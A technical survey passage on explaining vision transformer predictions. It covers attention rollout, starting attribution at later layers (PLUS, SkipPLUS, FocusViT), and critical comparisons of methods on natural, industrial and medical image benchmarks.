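Rollout begins at the first layer to trace information back to the input patches. Layer skipping begins the calculation at a later layer, called the start layer, so it gives up part of that trace. This often improves a map's scores in removal tests, but it can also change which patch ranks highest.

In the three-token example, rollout over both layers gave patch a a score of 0.305 and patch b a score of 0.335. Without layer 1, the class token's row is (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), so a now has seven times the score of b. The attention weights can't show which ranking is right, because that depends on how much layer 1's attention really changed the tokens. Call this share β, write layer 1's matrix as (1 − β) I + β A₁, and leave layer 2 as it was. The scores become

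```
score of a = 0.35 − 0.09 β
score of b = 0.05 + 0.57 β
```

Rollout assumes that β is 0.5, and skipping the layer amounts to assuming that it is 0. The order flips at about 0.45.

Using one β for all tokens is probably too simple, because the class token changes much less than the patch tokens in the first half of ViT-B/16. Suppose β is 0.1 for the class token and 0.5 for the patches. Patch a then scores 0.257 and patch b scores 0.191. Skipping layer 1 gets this order right but exaggerates the difference, because it ignores what layer 1 had already mixed from b into a's token.

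### PLUS and SkipPLUS

Mehri and colleagues proposed two ways of combining layers, PLUS and SkipPLUS, that work with any existing attribution method. Let L be the number of layers, counted from zero. Let f_l be the part of the network from layer l to the output, x_l the tokens that enter layer l, and A the attribution method. PLUS (Progressive Layer Unification through Summation) applies the method from every possible start layer and adds the maps. SkipPLUS adds only those from the middle layer on:

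```
PLUS      =  Σ A(f_l)(x_l)    for l = 0, …, L−1
SkipPLUS  =  Σ A(f_l)(x_l)    for l = m, …, L−1,   m = ⌈L/2⌉
```

In a 12-layer model, SkipPLUS uses start layers 6 to 11, counting from 0. It therefore skips the first six layers, half of the model, although the paper's title recommends skipping "the first few layers".

Compared with rollout, SkipPLUS makes two changes at once. It adds maps instead of multiplying matrices, and it drops layers. The three-token example shows that adding can reverse a ranking by itself. PLUS adds the rollout of both layers to the rollout of layer 2 alone:

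```
(0.36, 0.305, 0.335) + (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) = (0.96, 0.655, 0.385)
```

Patch a now has the highest score, although PLUS drops no layer. Adding the maps gives the later layer more influence, because layer 2 contributes to both maps and layer 1 to only one. In a 12-layer model, the last layer contributes to all twelve maps and the first layer to only one.

If rollout skips early layers but still multiplies the remaining matrices instead of adding them, its emphasis only moves from the model's first layer to the first layer included in the calculation. A rollout that starts at layer 6, for example, multiplies six matrices, and half of its random walks make their final jump in layer 6.

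For methods that produce a separate matrix for each layer, PLUS replaces the product of the matrices with a sum of the layers' maps. Mehri and colleagues point out that several published methods already do this. GradSAM is GenAtt with a sum in place of the product, and CAT sums input × gradient over the layers. LayerCAM, designed for convolutional networks, also adds layers, but first rescales the maps so that early layers count about as much as late ones. Mehri and colleagues advise against this rescaling for vision transformers, where they want early layers to count for less.

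FullGrad+, which did well with LibraGrad's corrected gradients, is also a sum over layers. The original FullGrad already includes a map for every bias in the network. Applying PLUS to it would count a late layer's biases again for each earlier start layer, while FullGrad+ counts each bias once.

The extra computation needed to add the maps depends on the method. Gradient methods need little, because one backward pass gives the gradients at every layer. DecompX has to carry its vectors forward again from each start layer. In a 12-layer model, this means 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 layer computations for PLUS instead of 12, and 21 for SkipPLUS.

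### Vanishing attributions

If a patch's share is small in every layer, multiplying the shares together can give a number close to zero. For example, a share of 0.1 in each of 12 layers gives 10⁻¹². Mehri and colleagues call this problem vanishing attributions and say it partly explains why rollout-based methods perform poorly on images.

A deletion test uses only the order of the patches, so small values alone wouldn't spoil it. Many values of exactly zero would, because the map no longer ranks those patches. ALTI sets negative contributions to zero within each layer, and a single zero removes every path that runs through it. On ViT-Base, ALTI combined with rollout gave maps that were almost entirely zero and did worse than a random map, but the same combination was competitive on EVA Large, a bigger vision transformer.

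GlobEnc had the opposite pattern, with usable maps on ViT-Base and vanishing attributions on EVA Large. GenAtt avoided the problem on every model tested. Vanishing attributions are therefore hard to predict from the method alone, but easy to detect by counting the patches that score exactly zero. Summing the layers' contributions also guards against the problem, since a zero in one layer leaves the other layers' contributions intact.

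### What the start-layer experiments found

Mehri and colleagues tested three classifiers: EVA Large with 24 layers, a ViT-Base with 8 × 8 pixel patches, and a ViT-Base for MURA bone X-rays. They used 5,000 ImageNet validation images and 2,000 X-rays from MURA's training set. They computed explanations for each image's true class and removed patches by dropping their tokens. Deletion and insertion each gave two scores, one from the model's accuracy and one from the probability of the class. A fifth score, average precision against object outlines, measured plausibility on the two ImageNet models.

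The published results are radar charts, which show how the methods rank more clearly than how much they differ. DecompX improved with PLUS and again with SkipPLUS. The SkipPLUS version beat every other method by a clear margin except on insertion with EVA Large, where AttCAT, an attention-weighted relative of CAT, came first.

In a separate experiment, Mehri and colleagues varied the layer at which the sum starts. Two starting points stood out, the first layer and the middle one. Scores didn't rise steadily as more early layers were dropped, as they should have if those layers only added noise. Settings that helped deletion also tended to hurt insertion. The researchers chose the middle layer after seeing these results, so the main comparison isn't an independent test of that choice. The risk of overfitting is modest, though, because they applied one rule to all three models.

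PLUS and SkipPLUS neither improved nor worsened GenAtt's results. This is unsurprising, since GenAtt's product over layers is already close to a sum. Dropping the early layers probably also changes little, because the class token hardly changes in those layers and the gradient-weighted entries in its row should be small.

The final benchmark shows each method in its best version, which gives a rough count of where skipping helped:

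| Best version | Methods |
|---|---|
| Sum from the middle layer on (SkipPLUS) | DecompX, ALTI, raw attention, plain gradients, input × gradient, FullGrad+, XGradCAM+ |
| Sum over all layers (PLUS) | GlobEnc, attention gradients, attention-weighted input × gradient (AttCAT) |
| Unchanged | GenAtt, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and three other Grad-CAM relatives |

Skipping early layers therefore helped many methods but not all. The table also makes PLUS and SkipPLUS look slightly better than they are, because a method with three versions has more chances of a good score than a method with one.

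The charts don't clearly show how much of the gain comes from adding and how much from skipping. The later LibraGrad tests suggest that adding alone can help a lot, since FullGrad+ scored far above input × gradient in those tests without leaving out any layer.

Skipping early layers may help DecompX further because DecompX treats attention weights and other quantities as constants, so each extra layer adds another approximation between the token and the class score. Example maps from Mehri and colleagues are noisy when DecompX starts in the first layers and cleaner when it starts later. Cleaner maps are only evidence of plausibility, but the removal scores also support skipping early layers.

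### Letting validation images choose the layer

A fixed midpoint ignores differences between models. *FocusViT* instead selects the start layer m* that gives the best faithfulness score on validation images, for example the best area under an insertion or deletion curve. For each layer it multiplies attention weights by their gradients and sets negative products to zero, as GenAtt does. It then weights each head by the size of its gradients and adds the layers:

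```
wₕ  = Σ|∇Aₕ| / Σₖ Σ|∇Aₖ|
map = Σ (l ≥ m*)  Σₕ wₕ (Aₕ ⊙ ∇Aₕ)⁺
```

The head weights wₕ are computed separately for each layer. The published abstract of *FocusViT* describes the selection of the start layer as "validation-based", so the start layer depends on the model and dataset but not on the individual image.

The paper's formula uses the gradient of the loss, but other passages mention the class logits, so anyone implementing this should check the gradient's sign. A patch that supports the class raises the class's logit but lowers the usual cross-entropy loss. Setting negative products to zero when using the gradient of that loss would therefore discard the evidence for the class and keep the evidence against it.

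The experiments used a ViT-Base fine-tuned on five image datasets. The table gives the faithfulness correlation, which compares the scores of parts of the image with how much the model's output changes when those parts are removed. A perfect correlation would be 1.

| Dataset | FocusViT | Rollout | Relevance propagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 0.0350 | 0.0216 | 0.0323 | 0.0293 |
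| Stanford Dogs | 0.0336 | 0 | 0.0233 | 0 |
| MIT Indoor-67 | 0.0500 | 0.0463 | 0.0186 | 0.0211 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.1558 | 0.0152 | 0.0122 | 0.0087 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.0635 | 0.0239 | 0.0063 | 0.0197 |

FocusViT ranks first on every dataset, but nearly all the correlations are close to zero. On flowers its lead over relevance propagation is 0.0027, and the table gives no confidence intervals. The two scores of exactly 0 on Stanford Dogs may come from a failed run. The difference is large only on Caltech-101, where the correlation is still weak.

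*FocusViT* also reports the least change under small disturbances of the image on three of the five datasets, and the lowest sparseness on all five. The paper counts low sparseness as good and describes the maps as sharper. But the sparseness measure it cites is normally a Gini index, where a higher value means a more concentrated map. If the paper used it in that form, FocusViT's maps were the most spread out of the six methods compared.

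These experiments don't isolate the effect of skipping layers, because they compare the complete method only with other methods and not with a version of FocusViT that starts at the first or middle layer. *FocusViT* presents its selection as an improvement on SkipPLUS but doesn't include SkipPLUS in the comparison or report which start layers the validation step chose. The gains could come from the head weights or from adding the layers. Skipping may well account for little of the improvement, since GenAtt gained nothing from SkipPLUS and FocusViT's layer maps are closely related to GenAtt's.

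### Filtering values, or keeping every layer

The statistical filter of Ayyar and colleagues discards weak values rather than layers, although it can look like layer skipping. For each head, they first multiply the attention matrices of all the layers. They then calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values in the product and keep only values of at least μ + Kσ, where the user sets K. These become 1 and the rest become 0. Finally, they add up the heads, weighting each by the largest value it had before filtering.

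The early layers have therefore shaped every value the filter keeps. The filter can remove the faint, even background that a long product tends to leave, but it can't correct a high patch score that comes from an uninformative early layer.

On photographs of Mexican buildings, the filtered maps had a deletion area of 0.323, compared with 0.345 for rollout (lower is better). On SALICON, a set of scenes with several objects, the areas were 0.323 for the filtered maps and 0.324 for rollout. These differences are small and can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because the filtered method also keeps the heads separate and weights them differently.

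Another approach keeps every layer but counts each according to its contribution. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025) multiply the class token's attention weights by the value vectors, weight the result by its effect on the class score, and add the maps from all layers. A patch with a large attention weight but a short value vector in an early layer then contributes little, so there is less need to drop that layer by hand.

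On ViT-Base, for images the model classified correctly, Liao and colleagues' method had an insertion area of 51.06% and a deletion area of 12.90% for the predicted class, compared with 48.96% and 14.37% for GenAtt. So a method can do well in removal tests without skipping any layers. Liao and colleagues didn't vary the start layer, so it's unknown whether skipping would have improved their maps further.

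The ablation of Transformer Attribution gives a more direct comparison, but only between using all layers and using the last layer alone. The map was slightly worse with the last layer alone.

### Does a late token still represent its patch?

The main objection to skipping early layers is that it brings back the problem rollout was meant to solve. A map that starts at layer m scores the tokens entering that layer, which already mix information from different patches, but displays each score at the token's original position in the image. In the earlier example of the bird's wing, the map could highlight the patch of sky.

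Defenders of skipping can reply that deletion tests remove patches at the input, before the first layer. If a map ranks the patch of sky highly but the useful information came from the wing, deleting the sky should hardly lower the class probability, and the map should do badly. DecompX did better in these tests with SkipPLUS than when it traced every score back to the input. Ghiasi and colleagues found that features stay tied to their regions until the last layer, which also supports the reply.

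This is good evidence about a model's maps on average, but weaker evidence about any single map. A deletion test barely detects information that moved between two neighbouring patches of the same dog. The masking method also affects what the test measures. Mehri and colleagues drop tokens partly because a model may use a patch as a scratchpad, so a background patch can correctly rank high in the test even though nothing visible in it supports the prediction.

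Another way to examine late tokens is to decode them. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied each model's classification head to its patch tokens, usually just before the last layer, and recorded the score for the true class. For CLIP models, which have no classification head, they used the similarity between each patch token and a caption naming the class. They then compared the average score of the object's patches with that of the background patches. The table gives the share of images in which the object's patches scored higher.

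| Model | Object scores higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% |
| ViT-B/16 trained with SAM | 6.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. In DeiT-S and the SAM-trained ViT-B/16, the decoded map is inverted, with higher scores on the background than on the object. The inverted models also classify well, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the inversion. Every CLIP-style model in the study was inverted, with shares between 1.5% and 22.5%.

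The pattern can differ between classes in the same model and between training runs. Just before the last layer of DINOv2-L, the decoded maps were inverted for animals, but for other objects they showed no clear preference. When Schaffer and colleagues trained small vision transformers on artificial images, runs that differed only in random seed sometimes produced opposite patterns.

A patch token's decoded score does not measure how much the token contributes to the prediction, so these inversions don't establish the objection, although they seem to support it. The classification head was not trained to decode patch tokens, and information from them reaches the class token only through the value and output projections. A token with a low decoded score for "dog" can still raise the model's "dog" score if those projections reverse the token's direction.

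Schaffer and colleagues prove that two transformers can give the same class scores for every image while their decoded maps rank the object and the background in opposite orders on average. They construct a one-layer transformer whose value matrix is proportional to a number α, and choose the other weights so that the class scores are the same for every positive α and every α of −1 or below. Replacing any patch therefore affects all these versions equally. But the object's token decodes to a higher score on average than the background when α is positive, and to a lower one when α is −1 or below. An attribution method that follows the value vectors could give the right map in both cases.

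Schaffer and colleagues showed that a late token's position is not a reliable guide to where its decoded class information comes from, even within one architecture. They tested decoding, not gradient-based attribution, so their results don't show that maps that start at a late layer fail on inverted models. The SkipPLUS experiments covered three models, none of them a DeiT-S, a SAM-trained model or a CLIP model, so the midpoint rule needs to be tested on those before anyone uses it on them.

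Decoding also gives weak support for skipping early layers. In ViT-B/16, the decoded scores hardly distinguished objects from background in the early layers, but did so better in deeper ones. However, an early token may hold a useful texture or edge in a form that the classification head can't use, so the prediction may still depend on layers that can't be decoded.

### The case for the first layer

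Hu and colleagues do the opposite and use the first layer for their raw-attention baseline. They describe it as more faithful than deeper layers because its tokens have mixed less. They make this claim only once, in an appendix, citing earlier work by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, and none of their experiments compares layers.

In the main comparison, raw attention located ImageNet objects less well than any other method. Its mean IoU on ViT was 0.54, compared with 0.56 for rollout and 0.62 for Transformer Attribution. These scores measure how well each map matches object outlines while an attacker disturbs the images, so they are weak evidence of faithfulness.

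First-layer attention correctly shows which patches the class token draws information from, because each patch token still depends only on its own patch. But each head in that layer acts as a fixed filter for the class token and can't respond to the image as a whole. A patch can also receive a large attention weight there without affecting anything that later layers use.

Abnar and Zuidema found that first-layer attention agreed well with word importance in one small text model. On images, however, raw attention did best in the benchmark by Mehri and colleagues when they added only the second half of the layers. That comparison doesn't include first-layer attention alone, so it doesn't directly test the claim by Hu and colleagues, but it does make the first layer a poor default for a vision transformer.

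### Choosing and reporting a start layer

Starting the explanation at a later layer leaves fewer approximations between a score and the prediction, but makes it less certain which part of the image the score belongs to. The best starting layer depends on the model and the attribution method, so measuring it is safer than adopting a fixed rule.

1. **Fix everything else.** Choose the attribution method, the target class, the kind of masking and the rule for combining layers before comparing start layers. If both adding and skipping are new, test adding with all layers first. Otherwise the benefit of adding may look like a benefit of skipping.
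2. **Set aside validation images.** Include the classes that matter in use, since the best start may differ between them. Keep these images separate from the ones used to report the final scores.
3. **Try the whole range.** For a 12-layer model, start layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 11, counted from zero, are enough for a first curve. Run a random map with the same masking.
4. **Prefer the earliest start that does about as well as the best.** Its tokens have mixed less, so their positions are more trustworthy.
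5. **Check the location.** Change the pixels of one patch and measure how far each token entering the chosen start layer moves. If most of the movement occurs in other patches' tokens, start earlier or describe the map as showing tokens instead of image regions.
6. **Repeat the comparison for every new model.** A change of size, training method or even random seed may change the result.

Suppose the gap between least-important-first and most-important-first removal is as follows, and differences below 0.02 are within the uncertainty:

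| Start layer (from zero) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (higher is better) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Layers 6 and 8 have the highest values, but layer 4 is the better choice because it does about as well with two fewer rounds of mixing. The full curve belongs in the report because it shows how much the result depends on the setting.

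The effect of the starting layer still needs to be checked on each image. If patch a ranks above patch b when rollout starts at layer 4 but below it when rollout starts at layer 6, the map can't show which patch mattered more. Removing each patch in turn and recording the class score tests this directly.

A caption should contain enough detail for someone else to reproduce the map. For example, it could read "DecompX for the predicted class, summed over start layers 4 to 11 of 12, counted from zero. We chose layer 4 by dropping tokens on 500 validation images and computed the scores on 1,000 other images." The caption should include the numbering convention because layer 6 counted from zero is layer 7 counted from one, and a map that starts one layer off can look just as convincing.

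## How the methods compare on natural, industrial and medical images

Comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 rank the same methods differently. For example, rollout comes last on ordinary photographs but beats last-layer attention on maps of silicon wafers. Most of these studies compare attention maps with at least one method that doesn't use attention weights as scores, usually Grad-CAM or RISE.

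### Grad-CAM, RISE and ViT-CX

Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a class score over all positions, separately for each feature channel. It then adds up the channels, weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. In ViT-B/16, the channels are the 768 numbers in each patch token. The final patch tokens have no effect on the class score, so their gradients are zero and a map made from them is blank. The usual solution is to use the tokens that enter the last layer's attention step.

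RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues published with the deletion and insertion tests, treats the model as a black box. It covers random parts of the image thousands of times and records the class probability each time. A pixel scores highly if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

*ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random masks with masks made from the patch tokens. Each of the 768 channels gives one soft mask, and merging similar masks leaves about 63 per image. ViT-CX then measures how each mask affects the class probability and corrects for some pixels appearing in more masks than others.

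The way pixels are covered can affect the prediction. In one example, setting a goldfish's pixels to zero left a goldfish-shaped hole, and ViT-B/16 still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973. Adding a little random noise to the covered pixels reduced this to 0.005. ViT-CX therefore adds noise when it measures a mask's effect.

The table gives deletion areas (lower is better) and insertion areas (higher is better) for 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

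| Method | ViT-B deletion | ViT-B insertion | DeiT-B deletion | DeiT-B insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.251 | 0.517 | 0.406 | 0.642 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.201 | 0.542 | 0.286 | 0.717 |
| GenAtt | 0.209 | 0.549 | 0.271 | 0.736 |
| RISE | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.456 | 0.250 | 0.743 |
| ViT-CX | 0.161 | 0.620 | 0.211 | 0.802 |

ViT-CX leads every column, but the order below it depends on the test. For both models, Grad-CAM beats RISE on deletion but loses to it on insertion. These results are from 2022 and don't cover newer gradient methods, such as those that use LibraGrad's corrections.

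### Photographs with one class or two

Su and Luo's own method, BiCAM, in effect multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class, as GenAtt does, so the result also depends on the value vectors. Unlike GenAtt, it keeps negative values, softens the attention weights and adds up only the last eight of 12 layers.

They compared it on ViT-B/16 with rollout, Transformer Attribution (a relevance propagation method) and AGCAM, which also combines attention with class gradients. Each score is the difference between the results of removing the least important patches first and removing the most important patches first, and higher is better.

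| Images | Rollout | Relevance propagation | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

VOC and COCO contain everyday scenes, and each image used here has objects of two classes. Rollout trails relevance propagation by 0.07 on ImageNet, but by 0.25 on VOC and 0.22 on COCO.

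We would expect this result from a map that ignores the class. Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle and rollout ranks the dog's patches first. Removing those patches should lower the model's score for "dog" but hardly affect its score for "bicycle". Most of rollout's deficit on VOC does come from the test that removes the most important patches first, where its area was 0.71, compared with 0.52 for relevance propagation (lower is better).

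VOC photographs differ from ImageNet's in other ways, and a comparison with one-class VOC images would have separated these effects. An experiment with different numbers of layers gives some further support for the class explanation. On the VOC images, BiCAM scored 0.35 with the last layer alone, more than twice rollout's score with all 12. Some of that advantage may come from the value vectors, which rollout also ignores.

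The same experiment is relevant to layer skipping:

| Layers BiCAM adds up | Gap between removal orders | IoU with object outlines |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.475 | 0.284 |
| Last 8 | 0.463 | 0.370 |
| Last 4 | 0.457 | 0.209 |
| Last 1 | 0.350 | 0.149 |

Su and Luo chose eight layers and describe the contribution of the earlier ones as noise. Leaving out the first four layers made the map match the object's outline better, which supports their choice, but the removal test doesn't support it, because the map's ranking of patches became slightly worse. The removal result agrees with the SkipPLUS experiments, in which skipping layers didn't help GenAtt, the method closest to BiCAM.

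Scoring maps against object outlines was also misleading on ImageNet, where rollout had an IoU of 0.36 and relevance propagation 0.20. Relevance propagation marked regions that were almost entirely on the object (a precision of 0.91) but covered 22% of it. If the model recognizes a dog from its face alone, a faithful map can leave out most of the dog and get a low IoU.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

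In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven vision transformers of different designs. They used the same 1,000 photographs and explained the predicted class in every test. Only ViT-B/16 has a class token that attends to the whole image, so they ran rollout and AttnLRP only on that model.

The table shows four methods on ViT-B/16. The faithfulness estimate compares the scores for groups of pixels with the change in output when those groups are covered. The last column shows how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

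| Method | Highest point inside the object's box | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | −0.120 | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | −0.025 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.013 | 1.94 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.089 | 0.19 |

A random point falls inside the box in 61% of images, because the boxes are large and usually central. Rollout's 64% is therefore barely better than chance. Rollout also has the lowest faithfulness estimate of the 13 methods on this model.

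Rollout's maps were the most stable but also very diffuse. A uniform grey map would be perfectly stable, so this result is weak evidence in rollout's favour. The size of its lead over Grad-CAM also depends on the software. When the researchers tested their own version of Grad-CAM on 100 images, its sensitivity was 0.27 instead of 1.94.

The faithfulness scores are weak evidence for ranking the methods. The faithfulness correlation averaged between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method on every network, while scores for individual images had a typical standard deviation of 0.23. A statistical test found no significant difference in this correlation among the 11 methods that run on all eight networks (p = 0.57). The faithfulness estimate separated them somewhat better, but its p-value rose from 0.011 to 0.055 after correction for testing five measures. The small leads that *FocusViT* reported on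 the faithfulness correlation therefore deserve little weight.

Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which makes strong evidence against a class look like strong evidence for it. This doesn't change rollout or Grad-CAM maps, which have no negative scores. AttnLRP and several gradient methods do produce negative scores, so the comparison may understate how good those methods are.

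The benchmark was designed mainly to test whether a ranking of methods on one network holds on another. Rankings for locating objects mostly did not hold, and the rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order. Grad-CAM's highest point was inside the box in 98% of images for the convolutional ResNet-50 and 100% for Swin-B, but only 55% for EfficientViT-B2, which is below chance.

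EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation. The researchers found that its final features vary much less across the image than Swin's do, which could explain why Grad-CAM's peak lands in the wrong place. The networks also differ in size, so the attention design may not account for the whole drop.

A poor map can still get a perfect score when it is judged against bounding boxes. When the researchers used exact outlines instead, only 51% of Grad-CAM's total score lay on the object for Swin-B, and 27% for EfficientViT-B2. A random map would get 18%.

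The same method can also score very differently on the same type of model. Xie and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box in 50% of images for ViT-B, compared with 93% in the newer benchmark. Rollout's results were much closer, at 61% and 64%, so different photographs or boxes probably aren't the main reason for the gap. A more likely reason is the layer from which each study took its features, although the two studies may also have used different trained weights.

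### Wafer maps and manufactured products

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) started with wafer maps, which mark each chip on a silicon wafer as passing or failing inspection. Their ViT-Tiny assigns each map to one of nine classes, such as "scratch", "donut" or "none". It has 12 layers with three attention heads each and divides a 64 by 64 map into 256 patches. They trained it from scratch with three different random seeds and tested each version on 198 maps.

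The deletion test set pixels to zero, the value that already represents the area outside the wafer.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Rollout | 0.211 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

The figures for rollout and last-layer attention are averages over the three training runs, and the others come from one run. Rollout consistently scored better than last-layer attention, with scores from 0.188 to 0.223 compared with 0.340 to 0.401.

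Rollout may do well on wafer maps because the evidence is simple. A failed chip is visible within a single patch, so even the fixed filters of the first layer could detect it, and rollout's emphasis on early layers could therefore help. This is a guess, because Jia and colleagues did not vary the start layer. If it is right, skipping early layers would make rollout's attention maps worse.

Grad-CAM's near-random score on ViT-Tiny looks doubtful and may come from the choice of layer. Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last transformer layer, and the example map they print is blank. Grad-CAM produces a blank map when the tokens it uses no longer affect the class score. They confirmed that the gradients were non-zero in their two convolutional networks but report no such check for ViT-Tiny. The same doubt applies to their estimate that about 42% of rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM on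 convolutional networks comes from reading attention directly, because that calculation uses the ViT-Tiny score.

Like ViT Shapley, RISE had an advantage on the deletion test because it estimates the same effects that the test measures. Its score is still a useful reference for how much better than rollout a map can do. However, RISE has to run the model 4,000 times for each wafer map.

The researchers repeated the deletion test on one training run, blurring pixels instead of setting them to zero. Rollout's area rose from 0.221 to 0.693. Grad-CAM's area on ResNet-18 rose only from 0.486 to 0.559, and it moved from third to first among four pairs of model and method. Blurring a cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it visible for the model to recognise, which would penalise a map that had found the cluster. The researchers didn't test a random map under blur, so we can't tell whether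 rollout still beat chance.

The methods' ranking changed again on MVTec, a set of photographs of products and materials such as transistors and carpets. Jia and colleagues took a ViT-Tiny pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to label each photograph "good" or "defective". On 200 defective examples, the deletion areas were 0.656 for RISE, 0.770 for rollout and 0.857 for last-layer attention.

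RISE's win depends on the metric, the mask grid and the network. Rollout did better on insertion (0.855 against 0.792). When the researchers made RISE's masks from a 16 by 16 grid instead of an 8 by 8 one, its deletion area rose to 0.989 on a sample of 50 images. RISE lost to Grad-CAM on the other three networks, with the largest gap on ResNet-18 (0.886 against 0.413).

Jia and colleagues suggest that the pretrained networks have learned more varied features, which random masks probe less well. The task may also be a cause, because a covered patch on a carpet or a transistor can look like a defect, and the probability of "defective" may then stay high whatever the tester removes. In that case RISE would have little change to measure, and even an accurate explanation would gain little on the deletion test. This is less of a problem for wafer maps, because every wafer map normally contains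 zeros.

### Wounds, cells and scans

In *TransUNet-GradCAM*, Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025) compared rollout with Grad-CAM on a network that outlines foot ulcers in photographs. The network has six transformer layers between convolutional layers. Grad-CAM placed 87% of its total score inside the wound outline drawn by experts, and rollout placed 10% there. Grad-CAM's result isn't surprising, because it uses the gradients of the network's output, which is itself an outline of the wound.

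Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM in the removal test. Asare and colleagues subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area and got −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM on 200 images, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). On a subset of 50 images, rollout also had the lower deletion area (0.0184 against 0.0203), but that difference was not significant (p = 0.058).

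Both differences are negative, although a good map should have a larger insertion area than deletion area. A random order would average zero and beat both methods if the test covers the whole image with a single kind of fill, but it could do worse than either if the test covers only the highest-ranked pixels. The study doesn't include a random map, so rollout's lead doesn't establish that it is faithful.

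Retraining the network without its transformer layers barely changed its overlap with the expert outlines (a Dice score of 0.808, compared with 0.804 for the full network). Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded text datasets on which attention made similarly little difference. The full network may still use its attention, but a rollout map covers only the transformer layers, which the task doesn't require.

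*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compares Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans, using ViT, DeiT, DINO and Swin. It reports that Grad-CAM with DINO produced the most faithful and best localised maps, while Gradient Attention Rollout produced more scattered ones. Poolpol and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost equally on breast MRI, so Grad-CAM's advantage may not extend to other kinds of scan.

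### Chest X-rays and vision-language models

A medical vision-language model passes image tokens from a vision transformer to a language model, which answers questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether heat maps from such models show the regions that affect the answer. They greyed out each of an X-ray's 256 patches, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer shifted.

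For the model MedGemma-4B, the researchers compared the size of these shifts with six kinds of map on up to 474 X-rays. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1.

| Map | Rank correlation with the effect of covering patches |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.26 |
| Rollout | −0.26 |
| Attention × gradient | −0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.28 |
| Winsor-CAM (a Grad-CAM relative) | −0.06 |
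| RISE | 0.01 |

None of these maps was a useful guide, and patches with higher scores tended to matter slightly less. This negative relationship may not hold generally, though. When the researchers accounted for the direction of each shift, the correlation for raw attention was −0.10 on this dataset but 0.06 on another set of X-rays.

Neither rollout nor the gradient methods did better than raw attention in this experiment, although gradients helped a great deal on ImageNet classifiers. Unlike the maps for those classifiers, these maps describe attention inside the language model, after the vision transformer has mixed information between patches. They may also highlight high-norm tokens, which the researchers could check by dropping tokens instead of covering pixels. The experiment is good evidence against reading the maps as image regions, but it doesn't show that the language model ignored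 the highlighted tokens.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used several controls that most medical studies lack. They moved each radiologist's box to a random place far away and found that MedGemma's attention covered the true box less (0.037) than the moved one (0.052). They also ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose maps matched the radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did. The test against outlines can therefore be used to identify a map that finds the disease. They give no such control for the patch-covering test, so it's unclear how high a correlation a good map would reach.

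The results for LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, show why a correlation needs a check on whether the model uses the image at all. Its attention had a positive correlation of 0.14 with the effect of covering patches. But the model gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases, so covering patches had very little effect and there was almost nothing for an attention map to explain.

The researchers also tested CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays that doesn't expose its attention to the image. They compared covering the radiologist's box with covering a random region of the same size. On one dataset, covering the radiologist's box changed the model's preference far more (a difference of 0.57). On the other, the difference was 0.04 and could have been zero. A hospital can use this test to check directly whether a model depends on a particular region, without a heat map.

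### Which differences come from what

The table lists the main results for rollout, with the methods in the same order as their scores.

| Methods | Model | Data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, relevance propagation | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Gap between removal orders (higher is better) | 0.27, 0.34 |
| Rollout, relevance propagation | ViT-B/16 | VOC, two classes | Gap between removal orders (higher is better) | 0.15, 0.40 |
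| Rollout, Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-S | Highest point in the box (higher is better) | 0.64, 0.93 |
| Rollout, last-layer attention, RISE | ViT-Tiny from scratch | Wafer maps | Deletion with zeros (lower is better) | 0.21, 0.37, 0.09 |
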